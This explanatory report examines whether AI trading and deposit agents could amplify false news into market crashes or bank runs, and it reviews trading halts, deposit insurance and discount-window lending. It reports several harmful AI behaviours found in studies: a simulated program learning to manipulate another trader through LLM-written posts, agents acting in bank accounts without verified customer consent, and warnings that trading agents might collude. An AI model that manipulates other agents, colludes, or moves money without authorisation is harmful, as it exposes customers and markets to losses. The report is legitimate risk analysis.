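Michael Barr discussed both trading and deposits in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November. He argued that traders who rely on a few similar models, trained on overlapping data, could respond to news in the same way. According to EconoTimes, a shared flaw in those models or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely. A forged headline would be one such input. This part of the speech was conjecture, since Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

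His warning about deposits was also conjecture. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents could respond to "yield differentials or stability signals" and move funds by themselves, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes".

Barr reported that major banks had already found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, and could not verify that the customers had agreed to it or that the agents were following the customers' instructions. He did not name the banks. Hale (2026) had reported much the same in October in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that banks were restricting outside agents because they worried about unauthorised transactions, security and who would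 pay for mistakes.

These reports show agents reaching bank accounts but no sign of a panic. An agent that a bank cannot identify might belong to a thief or to a customer who wants help with the bills. The restrictions on agents also make a run by agents harder for now, but they could backfire during a rumour if customers took a blocked agent as proof that the bank was refusing withdrawals.

The experts in Crosman's article are probably right that neither Meta's Muse nor any other agent will soon move all consumers' deposits out of their banks. They pointed to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. But a single bank can fail after losing far less than that, and 1,600 withdrawals were enough at Signature. Inertia is also less likely to hold back treasurers than households, because treasurers already move large sums as part of their job. And once a customer has given an agent control of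 an account, inertia may keep the agent in charge.

Agents already spend money outside the banking system. Charles reports that they have made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The count doesn't measure how much money they moved, and buying a service is very different from emptying a savings account.

### A slow drain that needs no rumour

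Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has described a different danger, in which AI agents move household cash from low-paying accounts to ones that pay more. Headlines also call this a bank run, but IBTimes UK's *Economist Warns AI Could Trigger a Bank Run* (2026) stresses that it could happen without any panic. Correcting a false story would not stop these withdrawals, because no false story would be causing them.

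It would probably also be much slower. If agents moved 1% of a bank's remaining deposits each week, the bank would lose about 41% in a year, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost 25% in a day. A bank with months to respond can raise its interest rates or sell loans in an orderly way.

The two dangers could still be connected. Paying more for deposits reduces a bank's profits, and a less profitable bank can absorb smaller losses when a rumour spreads. Customers who let an agent look for better rates would also have given it the access it needs to withdraw their money quickly. How the agent responded to a false rumour would depend on its instructions and its underlying model.

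### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

In economics, "herding" means copying others instead of relying on one's own information. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models herd in a laboratory-style investment game. Cook reported that the AI agents made more rational decisions than humans and were less inclined to follow market trends, which might mean fewer price bubbles. Barr had warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

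The experiment does not refute his more recent warning, because agents can act alike without copying each other, for example when they run the same model and read the same news. An agent that judges a headline without following the crowd is no safer if every other agent is reading the same headline.

Traders' errors tend to cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $5. If their errors are independent, some will guess too high and others too low, and their average estimate will typically be off by only about 50 cents. If a false report leads them all to make the same error, the average will be off by the full $5.

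*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a study called *Fin-Bias*, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in the text they received. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve result. The models may respond little to what other traders do and strongly to a document that looks authoritative, which would make them vulnerable to forgeries.

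*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in an experimental market where human players have tended to produce bubbles and crashes. Prices mostly stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, but the AI traders' final holdings were more alike than those of human players. Some models forecast prices much better than others. The survey cites another laboratory market where agents using GPT models produced bubble-like swings, so price stability may depend on the market's rules or the model.

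Similarity between agents can also make a bank run more likely. Suppose ten agents each control a tenth of the deposits at the weaker of the two small banks in the earlier worked example, where depositors no longer benefit from staying once 40% of deposits have left. Each agent has a 10% chance of withdrawing when it reads a certain false story. If they decide independently, the chance that at least four withdraw is about 1.3%. If all ten run the same model and always reach the same decision, the chance is 10%. The average withdrawal is a tenth of the deposits in both cases, but the identical agents are nearly eight times as likely to reach the 40% threshold.

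Using models from different companies might not help much. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a measurement from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Ten AI forecasters there were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

No study has shown this happening among AI agents in real trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, calls simultaneous selling by similar models "mechanistically plausible". *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard statistical measures of herding to live trading by agents.

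### False news in simulated markets

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closest to testing Barr's worry about manipulated inputs. It simulates a market for one asset, in which AI traders compare the price with their estimate of the asset's value, "noise traders" buy and sell regardless of its value, and a market maker adjusts the price as orders come in. Each simulation used only one AI model, and the researchers ran each version five times.

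Replacing noise traders with AI traders moved the price closer to the asset's true value with all three model families. But when the AI traders read the same misleading commentary, they mispriced the asset together and the market got worse. The more capable models acted more alike.

The same behaviour probably produces both results. Some models corrected prices better because they placed larger orders whenever they detected a gap between price and value. A model that trades heavily towards the true value will also trade heavily towards a false one if it has the wrong information. If every large trader used the same model, the market might have few doubters like those who seem to have ended the Pentagon dip in 2023.

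A single-model market is an extreme case, though. Real traders use different information and methods, and some firms would try to profit from mistakes made by their rivals' software. The result shows how a shared falsehood could do harm, but it can't be used to estimate how far the S&P 500 would fall.

*TradeTrap* (2025) tested individual trading agents. Researchers gave the agents false news but left the price data unchanged. An agent that chose its own steps overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs, and earned less than it had with genuine news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, responded very differently, so the software around a model can matter as well as the model itself. The experiment shows that false news can cost an agent's owner money. It could not test whether false news would move a market, because the agents' trades could not affect prices.

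Software can also learn to mislead other software. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which one program traded and controlled a language model that posted on an invented social network. By trial and error, the program learned to manipulate another trader that acted on the mood of the posts, and the program's profit rose by about 50%. Relying on sentiment made the other trader unusually easy to fool, and a more careful agent might have checked the claims against other sources.

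*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tried to find the point at which similar decisions become dangerous. It recorded how three models responded to snapshots of a market, then fed those decisions into a simulated market and added agents until it crashed. The models reacted differently to falling prices, which is somewhat reassuring because a model that keeps buying can absorb another's sales. But the forecasting result suggests that models may still make some of the same kinds of mistakes.

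### Simulated depositors

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors who could stay or withdraw in each of 12 rounds. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first and then by selling assets at a discount. If depositors stayed until the end, the bank could survive and they would earn about 11%. Each agent knew its own position and saw the bank's public finances one round late, but could not talk to the others or see their individual choices.

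In every round, each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. Fu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of seven models, using the same model for all 15 depositors. The bank failed in 77% of the runs, although nobody had told the agents to harm it.

They also tested a case in which a borrower owed money to eight lenders. The loans came due in stages, and at each stage the lenders whose loans were due chose whether to demand payment or wait. In another version of the bank game, depositors could form a coalition and promise each other not to withdraw. The table gives the number of successes out of five.

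| Model | Bank survived | Borrower paid all its debts | Bank survived when depositors could form a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The differences between models are more informative than the 77%, because Fu and colleagues set up the game so that failure was likely, though not certain, when depositors acted separately. A sturdier bank would have failed less often. Even in a version with more favourable conditions, though, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs with four of the models.

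When DeepSeek played the depositors, the bank survived every run, but when it played the lenders, the borrower failed every time. Claude Sonnet did better with the borrower than with the bank. A regulator therefore could not assume that a model that stayed calm in one game would stay calm in another. Five runs is also a very small sample. A bank with a 45% chance of surviving each run would still fail all five about one time in twenty.

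The promises made the bank much less likely to fail. Its failure rate fell to 26% with coalitions and to 29% with unpaid agreements that the bank proposed. Paying depositors to stay helped less, leaving the rate at 46%, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Early promises helped most, apparently because agents that could see money committed to the bank had less reason to expect a run. These visible commitments acted as the kind of public signal Morris and Shin describe, in this case one that helped the bank.

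The simulator enforced each promise for as long as the promise lasted, which would be difficult with thousands of real depositors. The nearest real example is First Republic in 2023, where a group of banks deposited $30 billion to restore confidence, but the bank still failed some weeks later.

The simulation shows that some AI depositors will run from a viable bank without reading a rumour. Because none of these agents read one, it can't show how much a false story would add to a run.

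Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated depositors connected by a social network. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, to stand in for human depositors, so their study is only indirect evidence about AI agents. In each round the model received information on the bank's condition, the depositor's insurance status, the number of others who had withdrawn and the posts of the depositor's contacts. It then chose to stay or withdraw, and could also write a post.

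Denser connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's condition was the same. Rajan and Ruaño also simulated the events of March 2023, using Twitter data to set the links between banks. About 81% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew. The simulated First Republic lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while a regional bank with weaker links to Silicon Valley Bank lost 6% and survived.

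The order of events looks realistic, but Rajan and Ruaño set some of it in advance. They decided how Silicon Valley Bank's condition would worsen and when First Republic would receive help, and they gave the banks that had failed in reality a lower failure threshold. The figure for insured depositors looks too high, since payment records from 2023 show hardly any run by small depositors.

Rajan and Ruaño also make a mistake when they compare their simulation with economic theory. They write that the Morris and Shin approach predicts withdrawals by more than 99% of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. But under the rule they state, people withdraw only if they estimate the bank's condition to be below 0.251, and they put its actual condition at 0.93. The rule therefore predicts almost no withdrawals, so the comparison does not support their claim that the simulation fits the facts better than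 the theory.

A more useful check compared the model with people in a laboratory bank-run game. Both became more likely to withdraw early when the bank was very vulnerable, but the model's choices varied less than the humans'. Real depositors include people who never read the news and people who panic without good reason. A simulation with too few of these people could overestimate or underestimate the speed of a run.

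### What central banks and international bodies fear

Officials mostly differ over which danger to emphasise. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 about people using generative AI to spread disinformation. Barr is also concerned about software acting on such material. In *AI and Central Banking* (Barr 2025), he had said that financial firms used AI mostly for routine tasks such as searching and classifying text, and were experimenting with it in trading and other areas.

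In a survey for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, 87% of contacts named AI as a major risk. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a possible slowdown in those companies' earnings. The 87% figure is therefore weak support for fears about rumours or runs.

Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, raised similar concerns in November. Investment funds could face withdrawals and have to sell assets if expectations about AI changed, EconoTimes reported. That would also be a rush to withdraw money, but it would follow real losses. He also warned that financial firms depend on a few technology suppliers.

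In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. She told central banks to expect further surprises. This pace is a reason to treat all the simulations as provisional, particularly those using older or smaller models, though more capable models will not necessarily make markets steadier.

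Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund was more concerned that automated trading might spread to other markets. Computers already do much of the trading in shares, currencies and government bonds. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), he argued that generative AI could bring the same speed to assets that change hands less often, and that agents trading with one another might collude in ways regulators would struggle to detect. His warning is also conjecture, but it points to a practical weakness, which is that circuit breakers and kill switches (which shut off a malfunctioning trading program) may work less well in private or fragmented markets than on an exchange.

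## Trading halts: how they are designed and how they have performed

American exchanges stop all share trading for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. The Pentagon story lowered the index by at most 0.31%, and the Associated Press hoax of 2013 lowered it by 0.9%. By the earlier calculation of how sales lead to more sales, an initial fall of 0.25% would grow to 7% only if each dollar sold led to another 96 cents of selling. Halts are a defence against that kind of spiral, whatever starts it, but they do nothing about brief dips like the two above.

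### Stopping the whole market

The current thresholds appear in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | When the rule applies (Eastern time) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
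| 20% | Any time of the trading day | Trading stops until the next day |

During a halt, investors can cancel their orders or enter new ones for the auction that reopens each share. On the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer assigned to the share can run the auction by hand if it is hard to set a price automatically. On its sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, software runs the auction within a permitted price range. If it cannot set a price within that range, it widens the range and repeats the auction five minutes later. If an index recovers from a 7% fall and then falls 7% again, trading does not halt a second time unless the fall reaches 13%.

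Regulators have changed the thresholds repeatedly, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) describes. The original rule of 1988 stopped trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, with the first halt at 10%. The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger a halt because the fall stopped at about 9%. It also happened after 2:30 p.m., when the 10% rule no longer applied. The reform that followed set the present thresholds.

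### One share, from the price band to the auction

A separate system called limit up-limit down (LULD) covers individual shares between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. It prevents trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan, the limit is 5% either way for shares above $3 in companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and this doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. For smaller companies' shares above $3, the limit is 10%. Cheaper shares have wider limits. For example, a 60-cent share can move 15 cents, or 25%.

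Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. At 11 a.m. a false report claims that the company has stopped paying its suppliers. Buyers cancel their orders, sellers cut their prices, and a minute later the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75. The share is now in a "limit state", and nobody can sell for less. If buyers take or sellers withdraw all the shares offered at $23.75 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, which it can extend by another five minutes.

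The exchange then holds an auction at a single price, normally the one at which the most shares can change hands. By now the company has denied the report, and these orders have come in:

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| $24.50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $24.80 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 |

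The share reopens at $24.50, and everyone who trades in the auction gets that price. If the company had said nothing, buyers might have offered only $22, and the share would have reopened at that price with a new band around it. A pause gives people time to check a story, but they may still not find out that it is false.

Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, about one pause for every nine limit states. Roughly 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. The thousand or so largest companies together had only about two pauses a week.

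The bands move with the price, so a sudden fall can trigger a pause when a steady one of the same size does not. If a share loses 1% a minute, its latest price is about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The system updates the average it uses only after a move of 1%, so the gap can reach about 3.5%, still inside the 5% band. The share could lose nearly 10% in ten minutes without a pause. A false story that spreads slowly among a small company's investors might never push the price to the limit.

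### European auctions and very short delays

European exchanges generally go straight to an auction, without a 15-second limit state. On Xetra, the main German trading platform, the software compares each potential trade with the share's last price and the price from its last auction. If the trade would be too far from either, continuous trading stops and a "volatility auction" collects orders for at least two minutes. The auction ends at a random moment, which makes it hard to distort the price with a last-second order. European Union rules require exchanges to have a mechanism of this kind, but each exchange sets its own limits, and Europe has no automatic continent-wide halt triggered by a fall in an index.

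IEX, an American exchange, uses a delay much shorter than a trading halt. It holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, about a third of a thousandth of a second, so that it can update its prices when a share's price changes on another exchange. This protects other investors from the fastest traders, who could otherwise buy or sell at IEX's old price. The delay is too short for anyone to check a headline, and the fall after the Pentagon story lasted about half a million times as long.

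### What a halt would do to a hoax

A market-wide halt might have made the Pentagon episode slightly worse. The S&P 500 had recovered by 10:11 a.m. because traders who doubted the story bought shares, which they could not have done during a halt. If trading had stopped at the low point, around 10:10, it could not have resumed before 10:25.

Another limit of the rules is that only falls in prices trigger market-wide halts. The tariff headline of April 2025 pushed prices up, and even a 20% rise on a false report would not trigger a market-wide halt, although individual shares could reach the top of their bands.

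Halts are more useful when buyers have disappeared, as they had before the five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash of 2010.

### Halts in practice since 1997

Trading stopped under the market-wide rules for the first time on 27 October 1997. The Dow reached the first threshold, a fall of 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and 24 minutes after that the index reached the second threshold, a fall of about 7%, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and their regulatory body, says that people in the industry thought the two thresholds were too low and too close together. With the second threshold near, some investors may have sold because they feared being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

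China adopted the same design in January 2016. A 5% fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market until the next day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility.

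The worst day for pauses in individual American shares was 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy drove prices down at the opening. Exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. The S&P 500 fell by just over 5%, too little for a market-wide halt, yet one large fund that tracks it briefly lost about a quarter of its value. Dealers normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, which pushes its price back up. That morning, trading in many of the shares was paused or had not yet opened, so dealers could not tell what the fund was worth.

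Pausing one security can therefore make another harder to price. The market-wide thresholds also depend on an index, which is only as current as the prices that go into it. After that August, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from all exchanges, which the Working Group thinks probably made the index more accurate in the next crisis.

That was in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 led to four market-wide halts in eight trading days.

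| Date | 7% threshold reached | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through despite the halts.

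It is less clear whether the halts calmed anyone. The Working Group thought they did, because prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. The SEC, which regulates the exchanges, found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Share prices also usually become less volatile after the morning, with or without a halt. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm, and made the rules permanent.

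None of these episodes began with a false report, so they show how halts perform when investors have real reasons to sell. A halt should do more good when a false report causes the selling, because 15 minutes may be long enough to show that the report is wrong, while a real cause such as a pandemic will remain when trading resumes.

### Does an approaching halt speed up the selling?

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the rush it is meant to stop. An investor can normally sell a little at a time as news comes in. If trading is about to stop, she has to decide at once how much risk to carry through the halt, and she will probably want less than usual. Other investors are in the same position, so they will buy her shares only at a lower price, which moves the market closer to the price that triggers the halt.

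In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this reasoning mathematically, comparing a market with a circuit breaker to an otherwise identical one without. With the breaker, prices were generally lower. As the market approached the threshold, prices became much more volatile, large falls became more likely than large rises, and trading increased.

Higher volatility alone can make a trading halt more likely. Suppose an index is one percentage point above the halt threshold and typically moves by 1% over the next hour. If its moves are random, it has about a 32% chance of touching the threshold within that hour. If fear of the halt raises the typical move to 1.5%, the chance rises to about 50%, even without bad news.

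Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Market-wide halts are too rare to study on their own, so the economists looked for changes as the market moved closer to the nearest threshold. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading both rose, and that the rise in volatility accelerated near the threshold. These results fit the model. But a market close to the threshold has already fallen a long way, and steep falls make prices volatile even where no halt is possible, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the rule.

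The official review of March 2020 found no magnet effect, but its reasoning was weak. The Working Group pointed out that on all four days the index kept falling after the halt and then stopped short of 13%, so it did not seem to settle at either threshold. But the magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt, and trading lasted only one second before the halt on 16 March and a few minutes on two other days. The best evidence for the group's view is that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and turned back before reaching 7%, and that it came within a percentage point of the second threshold on 16 March without reaching it. These two near misses are too few to rule the effect out. The group, made up of exchanges, their regulatory body and advisers from large trading and investment firms, was also judging a system that many of its members operated or used.

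The WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found more direct evidence against the effect. It examined trades and quotes around the four halts, and traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. This could be compatible with Chen and his co-authors' results if investors hurry to sell while a halt is still some way off, then wait once it looks certain. The WFE's members run the halts, so they too have an interest in the answer.

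Studies of daily price limits, which stop a single share from trading beyond a set price, also disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calms down as a share nears its limit, the opposite of a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that shares were drawn towards their price ceilings, and more strongly when a market-wide halt was likely. On one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold, but only a small group of shares had hit their ceilings.

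The design of the halt probably explains some of the disagreement. In 1997 and 2016, the second threshold was two or three percentage points below the first and closed the market for the day, so investors who hadn't sold in time could be left holding their shares overnight. The second American threshold is now six points below the first and halts trading for only 15 minutes. Chen advises allowing larger falls before a halt in markets that are normally more volatile, and he thinks the American market would probably have been fine without the halts of March 2020.

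### Nights, early mornings and other markets

Several American exchanges, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, were due to begin overnight trading at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. Trading would run until 8 p.m. the next day, then pause for an hour before the next session, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders waiting overnight, a small sale can move a price a long way.

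The night-time protections are looser than the daytime ones. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each share has a fixed price band for the night. The starting price is the closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the floor is 20% below it. A share that closed at $50 and later traded at $47 could fall to $37.60, about a quarter below its close. For shares costing $1 or more, the floor must also be at least $3 below the starting price, so a $5 share could fall to $2. Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches its band. The exchange that lists the share can halt it, but the share then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session.

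The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. and the daytime bands begin at 9:30 a.m., so neither applies for five and a half hours. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges' joint proposal, explains that companies often publish results early in the morning and that prices should be free to respond. A hoaxer could also use those hours to spread a false rumour. Once they have enough data, the exchanges plan to replace the overnight bands with ones that move with the price, as the daytime bands do.

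The market-wide halts at 7% and 13% do not apply at night, when S&P 500 futures have their own limit. Until October 2020, futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, while the stock market's first halt came at 7%. Futures hit their limit before the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March 2020. Investors who still wanted to sell had to wait for the stock market to open, which may be one reason shares then fell 7% so quickly. The futures exchange has since raised its limit to 7%, and after a halt it reopens futures five minutes before shares so that traders have a price to go by. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal by the trading firm Optiver, recommends the same coordination before the stock market opens.

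Cryptocurrencies trade at all hours on exchanges in many countries, with no common rule for halting trading. If one exchange halted, its customers could move to another. Many platforms also sell a customer's holdings automatically when a position bought with borrowed money loses too much value, which can start a spiral of selling. In January 2024 someone took over the SEC's Twitter account and announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds, which it had not yet done. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post. Each move was less than 5%, so the American stock-market thresholds would not have stopped trading even if they had applied.

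### Halting trading because the news looks doubtful

Since price limits miss short hoaxes, exchanges could stop trading when an important report appears to be false. They can already halt a company's shares while it prepares an announcement. The SEC can also suspend trading in a share for up to ten working days if it doubts the information investors have about the company. In those cases the company is the obvious source to ask, but for a report of an explosion or a change in tariffs, someone would first have to work out which official knew the truth.

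People would usually be too slow to identify a false story and halt trading. Even the fire captain who checked the Pentagon story established that it was false only after share prices had reached their low. Software could react in time but would make mistakes. Suppose it checks 1,000 important headlines a year, ten of which are false. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones, it will halt trading 29 times, and about 20 of those halts will prevent investors from responding to real news.

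Officials make mistakes too, particularly when a company insists that its critics are lying. In February 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud drove down the shares of Wirecard, a payments company, the German regulator BaFin banned new bets against them for two months. The reports were right, and Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. The ban shows the risk of letting an authority protect a share from news it distrusts, although it was not a trading halt. An exchange with that power would also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from trading and from the companies it lists.

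A hoaxer could also exploit the rule. Under the present system, a false report stops trading only if it frightens enough investors to move prices by several per cent. If a doubtful report were enough, anyone who could make one look important could halt trading, and AI would make it easy to keep trying. Someone who stood to lose from a falling price could post an obvious fake to stop others from selling. Traders who expected a halt might sell as soon as they saw a suspicious headline, before finding out whether it was true, which would create a magnet effect triggered by news.

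If a rumour triggered a trading halt, many people who had never seen the rumour would hear that trading had stopped because of it. This could be dangerous for a bank, because a halt in its shares would give depositors a reason to wonder why trading had stopped while leaving them free to withdraw their money.

Chen proposes looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly, instead of relying on price alone. An exchange could, for example, track how many buy orders remain. In the 2010 flash crash, those orders fell by 99% in the futures market. A trigger based on buy orders would not require anyone to decide whether a headline was true, and it would probably not have halted trading over the Pentagon story, because dealers kept buying. It would need careful design, because a manipulator could place large orders and cancel them all at once to make the market appear to be failing.

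## Limits on withdrawals and purchases, and the backing behind banks

Most investors lose only time when an exchange halts trading for 15 minutes, but some bank customers can't pay their rent or their staff if their bank stops paying out for a few days. Governments therefore try first to give depositors less reason to run, and usually restrict withdrawals only as a last resort.

### Deposit insurance

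Deposit insurance is already in force when a rumour starts, so nobody has to act quickly to put it in place. How well it calms people depends on how much of their money it covers and how soon they would get it back.

| | Limit per depositor at each bank | Usual wait after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $250,000 in each category of ownership | Next working day |
| United Kingdom | £120,000 | Up to seven days |
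| European Union | €100,000 | Up to seven working days |

The British waiting time comes from Scottish Legal News' *Deposit protection limit to rise to £120,000 from December*. Britain also temporarily covers deposits of up to £1.4 million after events such as a house sale, according to the Bank of England.

A fully insured customer with one account and rent due tomorrow still has a reason to withdraw today, because the insurance payout may not arrive in time. Delays can be far longer than those in the table. Insured depositors at the Bulgarian bank KTB lost access to their money in June 2014 and did not get it back until December.

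More than 99% of American accounts held less than the $250,000 insurance limit at the end of 2022, Fortune (2023) reported, but most of the money withdrawn in the 2023 bank runs came from larger accounts. After the failures, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, proposed higher cover for business accounts. A bill introduced in March 2026 would raise the limit to $5 million at certain banks and credit unions for accounts that pay no interest, which many firms use for payroll. An earlier version proposed $10 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026).

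A $5 million limit would greatly help a firm with a $1 million payroll. It would have helped less at Signature, where the average withdrawal during the run was $11.6 million. A treasurer with $6.6 million still uninsured would have had good reason to leave. Another bill, from Congressman Andy Barr, would revive a version of an expired programme that could insure such accounts without limit.

Wider deposit insurance has drawbacks. American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports that the FDIC told Congress it might have to charge banks more. Fully insured depositors also have little reason to avoid a badly run bank.

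### Borrowing instead of selling

A bank in a run can avoid selling its loans at a discount if a central bank will lend against them. Suppose the central bank lends 70 against the 100 of loans held by the weaker small bank in the earlier example. The bank can then pay out 70 without selling anything. The loans eventually pay 120, so after repaying the central bank it has 50, less interest, for the depositors who kept the other 30 in the bank. Without the central bank's help, waiting became a mistake for depositors once withdrawals passed 40.

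Before a central bank lends to a bank, it needs collateral, meaning assets it can keep if the bank doesn't repay. If the bank offers loans it has made as collateral, the central bank has to check that the bank owns them and that no other lender has a claim on them, and decide how much they are worth. A bank that lodges its loans in advance can borrow the same day, but if it starts the paperwork during a run, the money may arrive too late.

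The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that Silicon Valley Bank had placed little collateral at the discount window, the Federal Reserve's lending facility for banks. The bank had not tested its ability to borrow there, and it couldn't quickly move securities from its other lenders and custodians. The main American payment system also closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, which was 4 p.m. in California. According to the review, better preparation might not have saved the bank, but the lack of it may have hastened the failure.

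On the Sunday after the run, the Federal Reserve opened a temporary programme that lent against government bonds at face value, even though their market price had fallen. Banks could borrow against those bonds instead of selling them in a hurry and taking the losses that make a run self-fulfilling. The programme stopped making new loans in March 2024, so a bank facing a rumour today can't borrow from it.

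Regulators have since urged banks to test their borrowing arrangements, and the Federal Reserve has introduced an online system for requesting loans. In September 2026 its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, outlined further changes, including coordination with the Federal Home Loan Banks, according to Campbell's *Fed's Jefferson* (2026). These government-sponsored lenders hold much of the collateral a bank might want to move in a hurry, so coordinating with them is directly relevant to what went wrong in 2023. But Kirkel and Xiao (2026), in *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity*, reported that new supervisory principles favoured funding from the Home Loan Banks over preparation to use the discount window.

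Even a bank with its paperwork in order may hesitate to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, because others may take the loan as a sign of trouble. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March 2026 that if banks use the window only in bad times, "going to the window signals that things are really bad" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said that the weekly publication of total lending, above-market interest rates and differing rules at the 12 regional Reserve Banks also put banks off, according to a summary of her remarks by Orrick (2026).

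If banks borrowed routinely from the Federal Reserve's discount window, a loan could cause less alarm. The *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a bill that would require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to take a test loan every quarter, and those with $10–100 billion to do so twice a year. Smaller banks would be exempt, although a local rumour could do just as much damage to one of them.

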